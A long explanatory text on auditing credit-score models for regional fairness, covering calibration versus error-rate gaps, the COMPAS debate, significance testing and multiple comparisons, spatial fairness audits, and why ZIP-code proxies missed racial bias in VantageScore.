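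If thin files mean that error accounts for half the variation in the second region, the best guess for a score of 680 there falls to 660. Two people who score 680, one from each region, now differ in real risk by 24 points. At a score of 600, however, the best guess is 620 in both regions. The line relating risk to score is flatter where there is more noise, and Blattner and Nelson found this flatter relationship among minority and low-income applicants. Their simulations confirmed that noise alone could produce miscalibration like that in their data if the groups' true risks differed.

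The effect of noise on error rates depends on whether the model accounts for it. Adding random errors to a good score tends to push some good borrowers below the threshold and some bad ones above it, which lowers the TPR and raises the FPR. A model that accounts for noise in its data instead gives most people a score near the average. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed this by training a diabetes risk model on deliberately blurred data for Asian patients. The share of those patients above the screening threshold rose from 81% to 97%, although the predictions were still calibrated. In a region where the average borrower qualifies for a loan, thin files could similarly raise both the TPR and the FPR. The TPR would then be high only because the lender was approving nearly everyone.

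### Bias in both directions at once

The two tests disagreed in *Credit Access in the United States*, where the score understated Black people's risk but also gave Black people who repaid lower scores than White people who repaid. To measure the second effect, the researchers compared people with no delinquencies before or after the date of the score, which the Minneapolis Fed describes as a test for "balance bias". Among 25-year-olds in this group, Black people scored on average over 30 points lower than White people, Hispanic people 13 points lower, and Asian people 10 points higher. The gap between Black and White people shrank by more than half by middle age but did not disappear.

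Everyone in this comparison had always paid on time, so the lower scores must reflect something else in their files, such as shorter credit histories. On average, those features predict trouble repaying, but they also lower the scores of people who have them and never miss a payment.

The identity helps to explain how both findings can be true. Treat White people as the first group. They make up a larger share of repayers than of defaulters, so the right side of the equation is positive. On the left, White people repay more often than Black people with the same score, and White people who repay have higher scores than Black people who repay. Both of these gaps are positive too, so they are two parts of the same total. (The match is only approximate, because the researchers also required a clean past record.)

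Reducing one disparity would probably increase the other. If a developer adjusted the score to mean the same risk for Black and White people, without making it much more accurate, the racial gap among people with spotless records would probably grow. A lender could face the same trade-off in a region with many defaults.

### Reading the results side by side

Two regions can have similar error rates for different reasons. A third invented region, East, has the same borrowers as North, but a faulty data feed lowers the predicted repayment rate of the 300 people in the 0.85 band to 0.70, so the lender refuses them. East's TPR is 55% and its FPR is 18%, close to South's 59% and 22%.

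Calibration distinguishes the two cases. In South, 30% of borrowers with a score of 0.70 default, as predicted. In East, only 20% do, because the group now includes 300 safer people. South has a riskier mix of borrowers, while the score overstates risk in East. Correcting the data feed would fix the problem in East but not in South.

An analyst can measure how much of a gap comes from the mix of scores by reweighting them. This keeps South's repayment rate at each score but gives its borrowers the same spread of scores as North's. South's TPR becomes 85%, so the mix accounts for the entire 26-point gap. Any remaining gap would come from differences in repayment at the same score. If the regions have no scores in common, as in the redlining example, that is a warning sign, and the calculation doesn't work.

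Corbett-Davies and colleagues recommend a quick calibration test that complements this one. The analyst regresses outcomes on predicted risk and group. If the group coefficient is close to zero, people with the same prediction have similar outcomes across groups, on average. Like the regional O/E ratio, this test can miss errors that cancel out, so it doesn't replace the curve.

The table lists the main patterns in a region compared with others at the same threshold.

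| Pattern | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| TPR and FPR both lower, good calibration | A riskier mix of borrowers, or a score that relies on a poor regional average | Reweight the scores, and calculate the AUC within the region |
| TPR and FPR both higher, good calibration | A safer mix, or thin files that leave most people near a good average | Reweight the scores, and compare their spread and the AUC |
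| Lower TPR and higher FPR | A score that separates good and bad borrowers less well, as in the LMI data | Compare AUCs for thick and thin files |
| TPR about equal to FPR at every threshold | A score with almost no individual information | Find out which inputs vary within the region |
| Observed default below prediction | Overstated risk, from bad data or an improving local economy | Check the data feed, then repeat the test on a second period |
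| Observed default above prediction | Understated risk, from a local recession or debts missing from credit files | Repeat on a second period, and check returns in each price band |
| Default rises too slowly as scores fall | Noisy or incomplete records | Calculate the calibration slope for thick and thin files |
| Equal error rates, poor calibration | Errors in the score that offset a difference in mix | Reweight the scores |

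These are starting points, since a region can have several problems at once. For example, a riskier mix of applicants and scores that overstate risk both lower the TPR, and a region with thin files may well have both. The analyst should also repeat the comparison of the two tests under different assumptions about refused applicants.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

People disagree about whether the gap in South is a problem if the mix of borrowers explains all of it. The argument became prominent in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be rearrested. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of White people as higher risk. Its makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were correct, which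 was possible because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that a gap of this kind "does not track anything about fairness". He discusses false positives. The equivalent mistake for a lender is a false negative, refusing a good borrower, and he says the same reasoning applies to both. Any procedure based on predictions will sometimes be wrong, but he considers it fair if it gives proper weight to the interests of everyone a mistake might harm. That means choosing the right threshold and using scores that mean the same thing for everyone.

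Long's main example is a caving trip that is dangerous for people over six feet tall. The organiser doesn't know anyone's height, so she excludes people with a long stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women. In his invented figures, she excludes 50% of the men who are short enough to go and 20% of the women who are. To equalise these rates, she would have to admit some men while excluding women who were no more likely to be too tall. A lender that wanted equal error rates in North and South would similarly have to approve people in South with scores it refuses in North.

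The case for equal error rates rests on what Elzayn and Goldin describe as a principle of horizontal equity, under which people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated the same. If repayment is what matters to a lender, two people who would both repay are alike, so it seems unfair that one has a 15% chance of refusal and the other 41%.

Long's side can reply that the lender doesn't know who will repay, so it can only treat people alike when the evidence about them is alike, and a single threshold on a calibrated score does that. This reply is strong if the evidence is as good as the lender could reasonably get, but weaker if good borrowers in South look risky because their rent payments never reach a credit bureau or because lenders turned them away in the past. Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit today can leave people with worse credit records tomorrow.

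In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman argues instead that calibration concerns what a lender should believe about an applicant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the lender does. She therefore looks at the ratio between the two kinds of mistake. At the 0.85 threshold, the lender in the example refuses 1.9 good borrowers in North for every bad one it approves, compared with 5.6 in South. Hellman would treat this difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as proof.

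But this balance also depends on the mix. The lender weighs a default against a lost customer the same way for every applicant, and the ratios differ only because more of South's borrowers have low scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the general point that fairness depends on what happens at the threshold, while error rates average over people far from it. So the difference in ratios can justify an investigation, but once reweighting shows that the mix explains it, the difference adds little evidence against the score.

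Critics also warn that equalising error rates can hurt the people it is meant to help. In their diabetes example, Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that using one threshold for everyone leads doctors to screen a larger share of healthy Asian patients than of healthy White patients. Doctors could remove the difference by changing the thresholds, but they would then miss some high-risk Asian patients and screen some White patients who don't need it.

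Lending is less clear-cut because the lender's and borrower's interests can conflict. A lender sets its threshold to make a profit, which doesn't benefit a good borrower who falls just below it. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. But they think a policymaker should argue for that result directly, since equal error rates may not produce it.

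A lender can equalise error rates by making its score worse. Suppose it stops distinguishing between North's 0.85 and 0.70 bands and gives all 450 people their true average of 0.80. It now refuses all of them, so North's TPR drops from 85% to 55% and its FPR from 50% to 18%, both within five points of South's. The score is still perfectly calibrated, but the lender refuses 255 more good borrowers in North and nobody in South is better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly matched false positive rates in the COMPAS data by blurring Black defendants' scores until the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance.

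This is a good reason not to make equal error rates a target, but comparing error rates is still a useful test, because the redlining score was also perfectly calibrated and only its error rates revealed the problem. The AUC within each region detects both tricks, since it drops whenever a lender discards useful information about the people there.

Some supporters of equal error rates, including Moritz Hardt and colleagues, hope that requiring them would push developers to collect better data on the group with more mistakes. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the gap may have nothing to do with poor data. In their analysis of COMPAS, the AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, even though Black defendants had a much higher false positive rate. South comes close to this pattern, with an AUC only 0.012 below North's. Still, the identity gives Hardt's side some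 support, because more accurate predictions would shrink the total gap whatever its cause.

The disagreement is largely about whether a lender may take repayment rates and the available records as given. If so, a single threshold on a calibrated score based on good information is hard to fault, and South's higher refusal rate is an unfortunate result of real differences in risk. If those differences partly reflect earlier refusals or missing records, the lender has some reason to improve the evidence before relying on it. In either case, 41% of the people in South who would have repaid don't get a loan, and a regional report should give that figure alongside the share of the gap that the mix explains.

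## Telling a real gap from chance

Two regions can have different error rates even if a score works equally well in both, because each rate comes from a limited number of borrowers and a few unexpected defaults can change it. Before treating a gap as a fault in the score, the analyst needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### How many people each rate depends on

The analyst calculates the TPR from repayers only and the FPR from defaulters only. In a region with 1,000 borrowers and a 5% default rate, the TPR is based on 950 people but the FPR on only 50.

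The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a rate p calculated from n people, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 defaulters and an FPR of 30%, the standard error is about 6.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, so the true FPR could plausibly be from 17% to 43%. A TPR of 90% in the same region has a standard error of only 1 point.

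This formula fails when counts are very small. If the lender approved none of a region's 20 defaulters, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the FPR were certainly 0%. The Wilson interval, which most statistical software can calculate, gives a more sensible range of 0% to 16%.

For a gap between two regions, the chance errors in both rates count:

SE of gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

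Suppose the TPR is 91% in one region and 85% in another, as in the US data on LMI areas. With 200 repayers in each region, the 95% margin on the six-point gap is about 6.3 points, so the true gap could be from slightly below zero to 12 points. With 2,000 repayers in each, the margin is about 2 points, so the gap is clearly real.

These margins are too narrow if the analyst had to estimate what refused applicants would have done. If 32 repayers from a random approval scheme stand in for 320 people, they still count as 32 observations. This is easier to account for with the bootstrap than with a formula. The analyst draws a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, then repeats the whole calculation, including any random labels for refused applicants. The 95% interval is the middle 95% of the results from a thousand or more such samples. If some people applied several times,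 the analyst should resample people rather than applications. The interval still depends on the assumptions behind the labels, so it doesn't replace the bounds on q.

### A clean result can mean too few cases

A test that finds no significant gap may simply have had too little data. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a study of fairness audits for medical risk models, recommend reporting the smallest gap that each test could reliably have found. At the 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detection, it is roughly

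minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where n is the number of relevant people in the smaller group. For TPRs near 88%, this is 9 points with 200 repayers per region and 3 points with 2,000. For FPRs near 30%, with 50 defaulters per region, it is 26 points. A lender that found no significant FPR gap between two such regions would have learned very little.

In Roy and colleagues' synthetic patient data, the largest gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. But the test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 33 points, so, as they point out, this result is no evidence that the model treated age groups alike. For 12 of the 15 characteristics they tested, the observed gap was smaller than the test could reliably detect.

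### Testing a calibration band

In Valley's 10% band, 56 of 400 borrowers defaulted, although the score predicted 40. If the prediction were right, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. The excess of 16 is about 2.7 standard deviations, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time.

Comparing Valley with Coast gives weaker evidence, because Coast's default rate has its own chance error, while the predicted rate is a fixed number. If Coast also has 400 loans in this band and 40 defaults, the gap is four points with a standard error of 2.3 points, and z falls to 1.7, which is not significant. A lender that has predicted probabilities should therefore test each region's default rate against them as well as against other regions.

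The analyst can also test all four bands together by adding the squares of their z values. The z values are 1.6, 1.8, 2.7 and −3.3, so the total is about 24. With a perfectly calibrated score, this total would average 4 and exceed 9.5 only 5% of the time. Squaring keeps the errors in the lower bands from cancelling the error in the top band, so this test reveals the problem that didn't show up in the regional O/E ratio.

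### 250 tests and 12 false alarms

A lender that checks 50 regions at five thresholds runs 250 tests. At the 5% significance level, it should expect about 12 false alarms even if no region has a real gap.

These tests are not independent, because everyone who passes a threshold of 700 also passes one of 680. If a region's TPR is 90% at the lower threshold and 85% at the higher one, the chance errors in the two estimates have a correlation of about 0.8. The lender should still expect 12 false alarms on average, but they will tend to cluster, with the same region flagged by chance at three or four thresholds. An analyst could easily mistake these repeated flags for confirmation that the gap is real.

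The simplest remedy is to run fewer tests. If the plan names one main comparison, such as LMI tracts against all others at the live threshold, that comparison needs no correction, and the other 249 can be used to search for local problems.

The simplest correction for running many tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. A gap in any of the 250 tests is then significant only if its p-value (the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference) is below 0.0002. This corresponds to a z of about 3.7 instead of 1.96. The six-point gap with 2,000 repayers per region has a z of 5.9 and passes easily. But Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when tests overlap this much, and it will miss moderate gaps in smaller regions.

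The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of flags that are false, say to 10%. The analyst ranks the 250 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.10 × 1/250, the second with 0.10 × 2/250, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that falls below its limit and flags that result and all those ranked before it. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) used this procedure on COMPAS to look for groups, defined by race, sex and age, in which people who were not rearrested were at least five points more likely than average to have a high-risk label. It flagged nearly every group of under-25s, which suggests that the problem affects young defendants generally and not only young Black defendants.

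### Intervals that hold all at once

An analyst can draw a band around an estimated TPR curve that has a 95% chance of containing the entire true curve. With n repayers whose outcomes are all known, the band extends about 1.36/√n above and below the estimate, which is 9.6 percentage points for 200 repayers and 3 for 2,000. The analyst can then use the band at any threshold, including one nobody planned to test, without further correction.

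Cherian and Candès extend this idea to many groups, which may overlap. Their method works roughly as follows:

1. Calculate each group's gap from the overall rate.
2. Resample the borrowers and recalculate every gap.
3. Record the largest change in any group's gap, after scaling the changes to allow for group size.
4. Repeat this many times, and use the 95th percentile of those largest changes to set the margin for every group.

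Since the margin allows for the worst error in each resample, all the bounds hold simultaneously about 95% of the time. Resampling preserves the overlap between groups, so the method can be less conservative than Bonferroni. Without the scaling, the bounds for small groups are too wide to use.

The guarantee applies to large samples. In simulations where all the bounds were meant to hold in 90% of trials, they all held in 81% to 87% of trials with 400 records or fewer, and in 88% to 91% of trials with 1,600. The researchers' free software, *fairaudit*, needs only predictions and outcomes from data the developer did not use for training.

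### Pooling small regions

Suppose that 50 regions each have 200 repayers and a true TPR of 90%. Chance alone would give their observed TPRs a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the lowest would typically be about 85%. Ranking the regions by observed TPR would put that one last, even though its true TPR is the same as the others'.

Partial pooling moves each region's rate towards the average, and moves small regions furthest:

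pooled rate = w × region's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

τ (tau) is the true spread between regions. The analyst can estimate it by subtracting the part due to chance from the observed spread. If the observed standard deviation is 3.7 points and chance alone would produce 2.1, τ is √(3.7² − 2.1²), or about 3 points.

Suppose two regions both have an observed TPR of 80%. The first has 50 repayers, so its standard error is about 4.2 points, w is one-third, and its pooled TPR is 87%. The second has 2,000 repayers, and its pooled TPR is 80.5%. The lender has good reason to investigate the second region and much less reason to worry about the first.

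Pooling can hide a real problem in a small region, because it treats an extreme result there as mostly chance. It also adds no data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) accepts that Bayesian models, such as partial pooling, may estimate fairness measures more accurately than raw rates, but argues that they don't allow the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. A lender can report both pooled and raw rates, using the pooled rates to decide which regions to investigate and the raw rates with their confidence intervals to show how uncertain the results are.

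### One test for a whole score

Hurlin and colleagues propose a family of tests that give a single answer for each kind of fairness. For equal TPRs, the analyst takes only the repayers and makes a table of approvals and refusals by group, then compares each count with the count expected if approval had nothing to do with the group:

test statistic = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With 200 repayers per region and TPRs of 91% and 85%, the lender approved 182 repayers in one region and 170 in the other. If both regions had the same TPR, the expected number would be 176 in each. The chi-squared statistic is 3.4, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 2,000 repayers per region and the same TPRs, it would be 34. The same calculation on defaulters tests for a gap in FPR. For calibration, the analyst makes one table of repayments and defaults by region for each score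 band and adds up the results.

An analyst can test all 50 regions together in one table, using a higher critical value, instead of running 50 separate tests. A significant result shows that at least some regions differ, but it doesn't identify which ones.

Hurlin and colleagues compared men and women rather than regions, using a German dataset of 1,000 loans. Most models built without gender passed their tests, although a neural network did not give men and women equal approval rates. One decision tree also passed, but when they changed only the range of settings the software searched, the resulting tree failed almost every test. A lender should therefore repeat its regional check after any rebuild, even one that looks minor.

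The passes are less convincing because only 109 women and 191 men in the German data defaulted, so an FPR gap of less than about 15 points would often have gone unnoticed. The researchers also tested these models on the same loans they had used for training. Their credit card data from Taiwan avoided both weaknesses. They tested the models on 8,575 clients not used for training and rejected the hypothesis of fairness in only three cases. Across six models and six measures, chance alone would produce about two rejections, so these three are weak evidence of a problem.

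### Looking for a problem nobody has named

All these tests need a list of groups, but *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a score is badly calibrated for any group, without such a list. The analyst uses part of the data to train a second model that predicts the score's errors, then ranks the remaining people from largest predicted error to smallest. If the predictions reflect a real problem, the actual errors will be concentrated near the top of the ranking. The analyst adds up the actual errors from the top and checks whether the running total rises higher than it would by chance.

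In simulations, this test detected problems more often than tests that divide people into fixed groups, particularly when the affected group was small. The choice of second model matters, since random forests were poor at detecting the errors of another random forest. In data from a San Francisco hospital, the test showed that a model overestimated the risk of readmission for some patients, apparently a small subgroup.

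A lender could search for a regional problem without drawing any borders by giving the second model each borrower's location or the characteristics of their county. This would produce one test result instead of 250. But Feng and colleagues designed the test to establish whether a problem exists, so the lender would still need to work out which places it affects. Feng and colleagues tried the test on medical records and online comments, not on credit data.

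### When defaults cluster

The calculations so far assume that neighbours default independently of one another. But when a plant closes, dozens of people in the same town may fall behind together. The analyst then has less independent information than the same number of unrelated borrowers would provide.

Suppose the 400 loans in Valley's 10% band come from ten towns with 40 borrowers each, and outcomes within a town have a correlation of 0.02. The variance of the number of defaults is then 1 + 39 × 0.02 = 1.78 times as large as it would be if outcomes were independent. The standard deviation rises from 6 to 8, and z falls from 2.7 to 2.0. With a correlation of 0.05, z would be 1.6, and the excess of 16 defaults would no longer be significant.

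An analyst can allow for similar outcomes among borrowers in the same town by resampling whole towns in the bootstrap instead of individual borrowers, but the resulting interval will be unreliable if there are only a few towns. In *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Majumdar, Flynn and Mitra (2022) instead test whether nearby outcomes tend to be similar and account for this when they measure bias.

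When defaults cluster, statistics also can't settle whether the score is faulty. If a plant closure explains a region's defaults, the score did understate risk there, but the lender may reasonably not consider it faulty. Researchers have taken two quite different approaches to such local differences.

### Should location make any difference?

Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*, define a fair system as one whose outcomes are independent of location. Their audit scans the map for areas where outcomes inside differ significantly from those outside, which avoids the gerrymandering possible with fixed borders. They argue that a home address should make no difference to mortgage decisions, for example, both to prevent redlining and to stop a lender from rejecting applicants in a poor area in order to attract wealthier people.

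This test needs only locations and outcomes, so almost any lender could run it. A lender could also run it on repayers alone to find areas with an unusually low TPR. But the test would flag South, where the mix of borrowers explains the whole gap, and it could flag a town where a plant had closed.

In the protocol from Jafta and colleagues, the regulator instead declares in advance how much regional variation to accept as legitimate and who counts as comparable. The auditor then maps where the protected group lives without looking at the outcomes, measures the disparity and its uncertainty, and compares it with simulated fair outcomes for the same population. The final report includes both the verdict and the regulator's declarations.

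The disparity measure comes from a companion paper, *B-Fair* (2026). It pairs people with similar qualifications from different neighbourhoods, and counts the pairs in which the person from the neighbourhood with the larger share of protected-group residents gets the worse outcome. Some pairs will turn out this way by chance, so even a fair system scores above zero.

Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities of 800 people. Outcomes in these cities clustered for harmless reasons, and in some cities the system was also unfair. Some audits used the true make-up of each neighbourhood, while others used estimates, as a real auditor would have to.

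| Standard for judging a city | Neighbourhood make-up | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legitimate clustering allowed | Known | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Tolerance borrowed from cities without clustering | Known | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| Calibrated on the audited city | Known | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Tolerance borrowed from cities without clustering | Estimated | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Calibrated on the audited city | Estimated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

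Each audit should have flagged 5% of fair cities. Audits that ignored legitimate clustering or used a tolerance set elsewhere flagged far more, because in some cities the legitimate clusters happened to overlap with the areas where the protected group lived. Calibrating on the audited city brought false alarms back to about 5%, but in the more realistic setting it also reduced detection from 27.4% to 22.4%.

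Two of the cities show how a borrowed tolerance, in this case 0.0441, can mislead a regulator. One city was fair but scored 0.0468, so it would have been flagged, even though a fair system there could easily score up to 0.0508. The other was unfair but scored 0.0405, so it would have passed, even though a fair system there would rarely score above 0.0396. More data only partly helped, as the borrowed tolerance still flagged 17.8% of fair cities when they had 1,600 residents.

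An auditor can also err by declaring too much variation legitimate. When the auditor knew each neighbourhood's make-up and allowed only broad regional patterns, the audit caught 47% of unfair cities. When the auditor allowed finer local patterns, it caught 15%, because those patterns could also account for the unfairness.

These results are a warning about tests that allow no regional variation. But the 15.9% is not the error rate of the scan that Sacharidis and colleagues propose, because Jafta and colleagues did not run that scan. Jafta and colleagues' own method requires knowing who belongs to the protected group, which most lenders outside the mortgage market don't record. It also misses regional harm that doesn't follow where the protected group lives. In the realistic setting it caught only about one in five unfair cities, so passing the test is weak evidence of fairness.

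A lender without those records can still use the procedure. It could first state which differences it considers acceptable, such as those explained by the mix of scores or by county unemployment, and then scan for areas worth investigating. For each area, it would simulate outcomes assuming only the acceptable differences exist and check whether the actual gap is larger than the simulated ones.

### Setting the tolerance

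A statistically significant gap is probably not due to chance, but it may still be too small to matter. With 200,000 repayers in each region, a TPR gap of 0.3 percentage points would be significant. Feng and colleagues warn that a test of perfect calibration can fail a model for errors that don't matter in practice, so they build a tolerance into the test.

The lender should base its tolerance on the harm a gap does. In a region with 10,000 creditworthy applicants a year, a three-point gap in TPR means 300 more refusals of people who would have repaid. The lender can decide whether to accept that before it knows which region is affected. It needs a separate tolerance for the FPR, where the harm is unaffordable debt and lending losses, and another for calibration. The calibration tolerance might be the size of error that would move a borrower into the wrong price tier.

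The analyst then compares the whole confidence interval with the tolerance. With a tolerance of three points in either direction:

| Repayers per region | TPRs | Gap and 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 91% and 85% | 6 points (4 to 8) | Exceeds the tolerance |
| 20,000 | 91% and 90% | 1 point (0.4 to 1.6) | Real, but within the tolerance |
| 200 | 91% and 85% | 6 points (−0.3 to 12.3) | Inconclusive |
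| 200 | 90% and 90% | 0 points (−5.9 to 5.9) | Inconclusive |

The last row would pass an ordinary significance test, but the true gap could be nearly twice the tolerance. Cherian and Candès consider it worse to wrongly certify a group as fairly treated than to wrongly flag one, so they require stronger evidence to certify than to flag. A lender can do the same by using simultaneous intervals to clear regions and the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to choose which to investigate.

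Jafta and colleagues warn against using the same tolerance in every city because their measure is above zero even in a fair system, by an amount that depends on the city. ECE has a similar problem in small regions. A TPR gap between two regions has no such built-in excess, so the lender can use the same three-point limit on harm everywhere. It still has to calculate the interval from each region's own data, allowing for clustering, and decide in advance which causes of a gap it will accept.

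The plan also needs a rule for inconclusive results. At TPRs near 90%, even a three-point margin requires about 770 repayers in each region, so results for many small regions will be inconclusive in any one year. The lender could add another year of loans, merge regions under its existing rule, or approve more applicants at random in those regions. Until it does one of these, it should report the region as untested.

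## What regional results say about groups that are not recorded

Many lenders that check a score by region suspect that it refuses too many creditworthy members of a protected group. They have no record of who belongs to the group, so they hope a regional gap will reveal the problem. It sometimes does, but a regional gap can be much smaller than the group gap that causes it, and it can also appear when the lender treats members of the group exactly like their neighbours.

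### How a group gap shows up between regions

Two invented regions, Lake and Ridge, each have 1,000 applicants who would repay. Members of a protected group make up 60% of these applicants in Lake and 10% in Ridge. In both regions, the lender approves 70% of these group members and 85% of the other applicants who would repay.

Lake's TPR = 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 85% = 76%

Ridge's TPR = 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 85% = 83.5%

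The group gap is 15 points, but the regional gap is only 7.5, because both regions contain a mixture of members and other people. If members have a TPR of m, others have a TPR of o, and members make up a share s of a region's repayers, the region's TPR is o − s(o − m). Subtracting one region's TPR from the other's gives a general rule:

regional gap = difference in shares × group gap

Here that is 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 points.

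Few pairs of regions differ in make-up as much as Lake and Ridge. If members were 30% of repayers in one region and 20% in the other, the same 15-point group gap would produce a regional gap of 1.5 points. The lender would need about 11,000 repayers in each region to detect that reliably. If it knew who belonged to the group, it could detect the 15-point gap with about 120 repayers from the group and 120 others. If members were 30% of repayers in both regions, both TPRs would be 80.5%, and regional results would not reveal the group gap however much data the lender had.

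A pass therefore does not rule out a large gap between groups. With a tolerance of three points, the lender would pass Lake and Ridge, whose shares differ by 50 points, even if the group gap were six points (3 ÷ 0.5). If the shares differed by only ten points, it would pass the two regions even with a group gap of 30 points (3 ÷ 0.1). A lender that reports a pass should also report the largest group gap that would still have passed.

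### Why the rule does not work backwards

An analyst who knew the shares could divide the regional gap of 7.5 points by 0.5 and get the correct group gap of 15. But this works only if each group's TPR is the same in every region, and regional figures can't show whether it is.

Suppose instead that the lender approves 70% of repayers in Lake and 85% in Ridge, regardless of group, perhaps because credit files in Lake are thinner. Dividing the 15-point regional gap by 0.5 gives an estimated group gap of 30 points, although the actual gap between groups within each region is zero.

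| Lender's approvals among repayers | Lake's TPR | Ridge's TPR | Regional gap | Group gap within each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 70%, others 85% | 76% | 83.5% | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| The same, but members are 30% of repayers in both regions | 80.5% | 80.5% | 0 points | 15 points |
| Everyone 70% in Lake, everyone 85% in Ridge | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 0 points |

Even in the last row, members do worse overall. Across the two regions, the lender approves 505 of the 700 members who would repay (72%) and 1,045 of the 1,300 non-members who would repay (80%). This gap of about eight percentage points arises entirely because a larger share of members live in Lake. To close it, the lender would have to find out what is wrong in Lake.

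Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for areas is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in 1950. US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, but immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

There is good evidence that group rates vary by place. *Credit Access in the United States* compares people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, with people from DuPage County, Illinois. White people from the two counties repaid at similar rates, but the repayment rate for Black people was 32 points higher in Norfolk. The racial gap in credit scores was 53 points in Norfolk and 92 in DuPage. These figures measure repayment and scores rather than TPR, but it would be surprising if TPRs were uniform when both vary so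 much.

### What the regional figures can rule out

Without assuming anything about how group rates vary, the analyst can still calculate a range for each one. Lake has 1,000 repayers, of whom the lender approved 760. At most 400 of those approved were non-members, so at least 360 were members, which is 60% of the 600 members. At the other extreme, the lender could have approved all 600 members and only 160 of the others. The TPR for members in Lake is therefore somewhere from 60% to 100%. In general, for a region with a TPR of T, it lies between

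(T − (1 − s)) / s and T / s

or between 0% and 100% where these formulas go past those limits.

Members make up only 10% of repayers in Ridge, so their TPR there could be anything from 0% to 100%. Non-members make up the other 90%, so their TPR must be between 82% and 93%. If the analyst assumes that non-members have the same TPR in Lake as in Ridge, the range for members in Lake narrows to between 65% and 72%, which is at least nine points below non-members. Nearly all of this precision comes from the assumption, which would be unjustified if the lender had thinner files for everyone in Lake.

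The ranges are narrowest where nearly everyone belongs to the same group. In an area where members make up 95% of repayers and the TPR is 72%, the TPR for members must be between 71% and 76%. A lender could use such areas to estimate the group's rate with few assumptions, but only for the members who live there. Members in mixed areas may have quite different incomes and credit files.

All these calculations use the group's share of *repayers*, which the census doesn't give. The census counts residents, including children and people who never apply for credit. If members are 60% of a region's adults but are half as likely as other adults to apply for a loan, they will make up only 43% of applicants.

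The shares move further when groups repay at different rates. If a region's borrowers include 600 members of the group, of whom 70% would repay, and 400 others, of whom 90% would, members make up 54% of the repayers and 82% of the defaulters. Using 60% for both would make the share too high for the TPR and much too low for the FPR. Calculating the right shares requires knowing how often each group repays, which is part of what the lender is trying to find out.

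### Testing VantageScore by ZIP code and by person

VantageScore 4.0 is an unusually good test of area proxies, which use the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood in place of their unrecorded race. The company behind the score tested its calibration with ZIP codes and found no racial bias, but researchers who knew each person's race found a large racial bias.

VantageScore's *Testing Methodologies for Credit Score Models to Identify Statistical Bias* (2014) describes the company's method, using an earlier version of the score. The analysts drew a random sample of a million people with credit cards and looked up the racial make-up of each person's ZIP code. In a ZIP code that was 30% African-American, 20% Hispanic and 50% neither, they counted each person as 0.3 African-American, 0.2 Hispanic and 0.5 neither. They added up these fractions in each score band and used a chi-squared test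 to compare the groups' default rates. If they sampled 100 people from that ZIP code, they would count them as 30 African-Americans, 20 Hispanic people and 50 others, but all three groups would have the same default rate at any given score because each was made up of fractions of the same 100 people.

VantageScore's *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) applied the method to VantageScore 4.0 for credit cards and first mortgages, and found no significant differences in any of 17 score bands. VantageScore (2021) repeated the test on data from 2018 to 2020 and got the same result. VantageScore (2023) called its latest tests "conclusive evidence" of equal treatment. The company's undated *Lender FAQs* also say that its models show no statistical bias.

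*Credit Access in the United States*, a paper by Census Bureau researchers and academics, used people's own answers about their race from census forms and surveys. It found that Black people with a score of 650 were 14 percentage points more likely than White people with that score to fall seriously behind on payments. VantageScore's test had found no such gap. To find out why, the researchers repeated the version of that test in a 2022 user guide, which used data from 2014 to 2016. They used their own credit records but replaced each person's race with the racial make-up of that person's ZIP code. This reproduced VantageScore's result, and they concluded that the ZIP code method was the main reason for it.

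This is strong evidence because the researchers could change the measure of race while keeping the score and credit records the same. A Federal Reserve study of credit reports from 2003, which used individual records of race as well as ZIP codes, had found a similar gap. The gap was still there in 2016 to 2020 when the researchers used each person's own race. This helps to rule out a reasonable explanation for VantageScore's result, that scoring had improved and the bias had faded since 2003.

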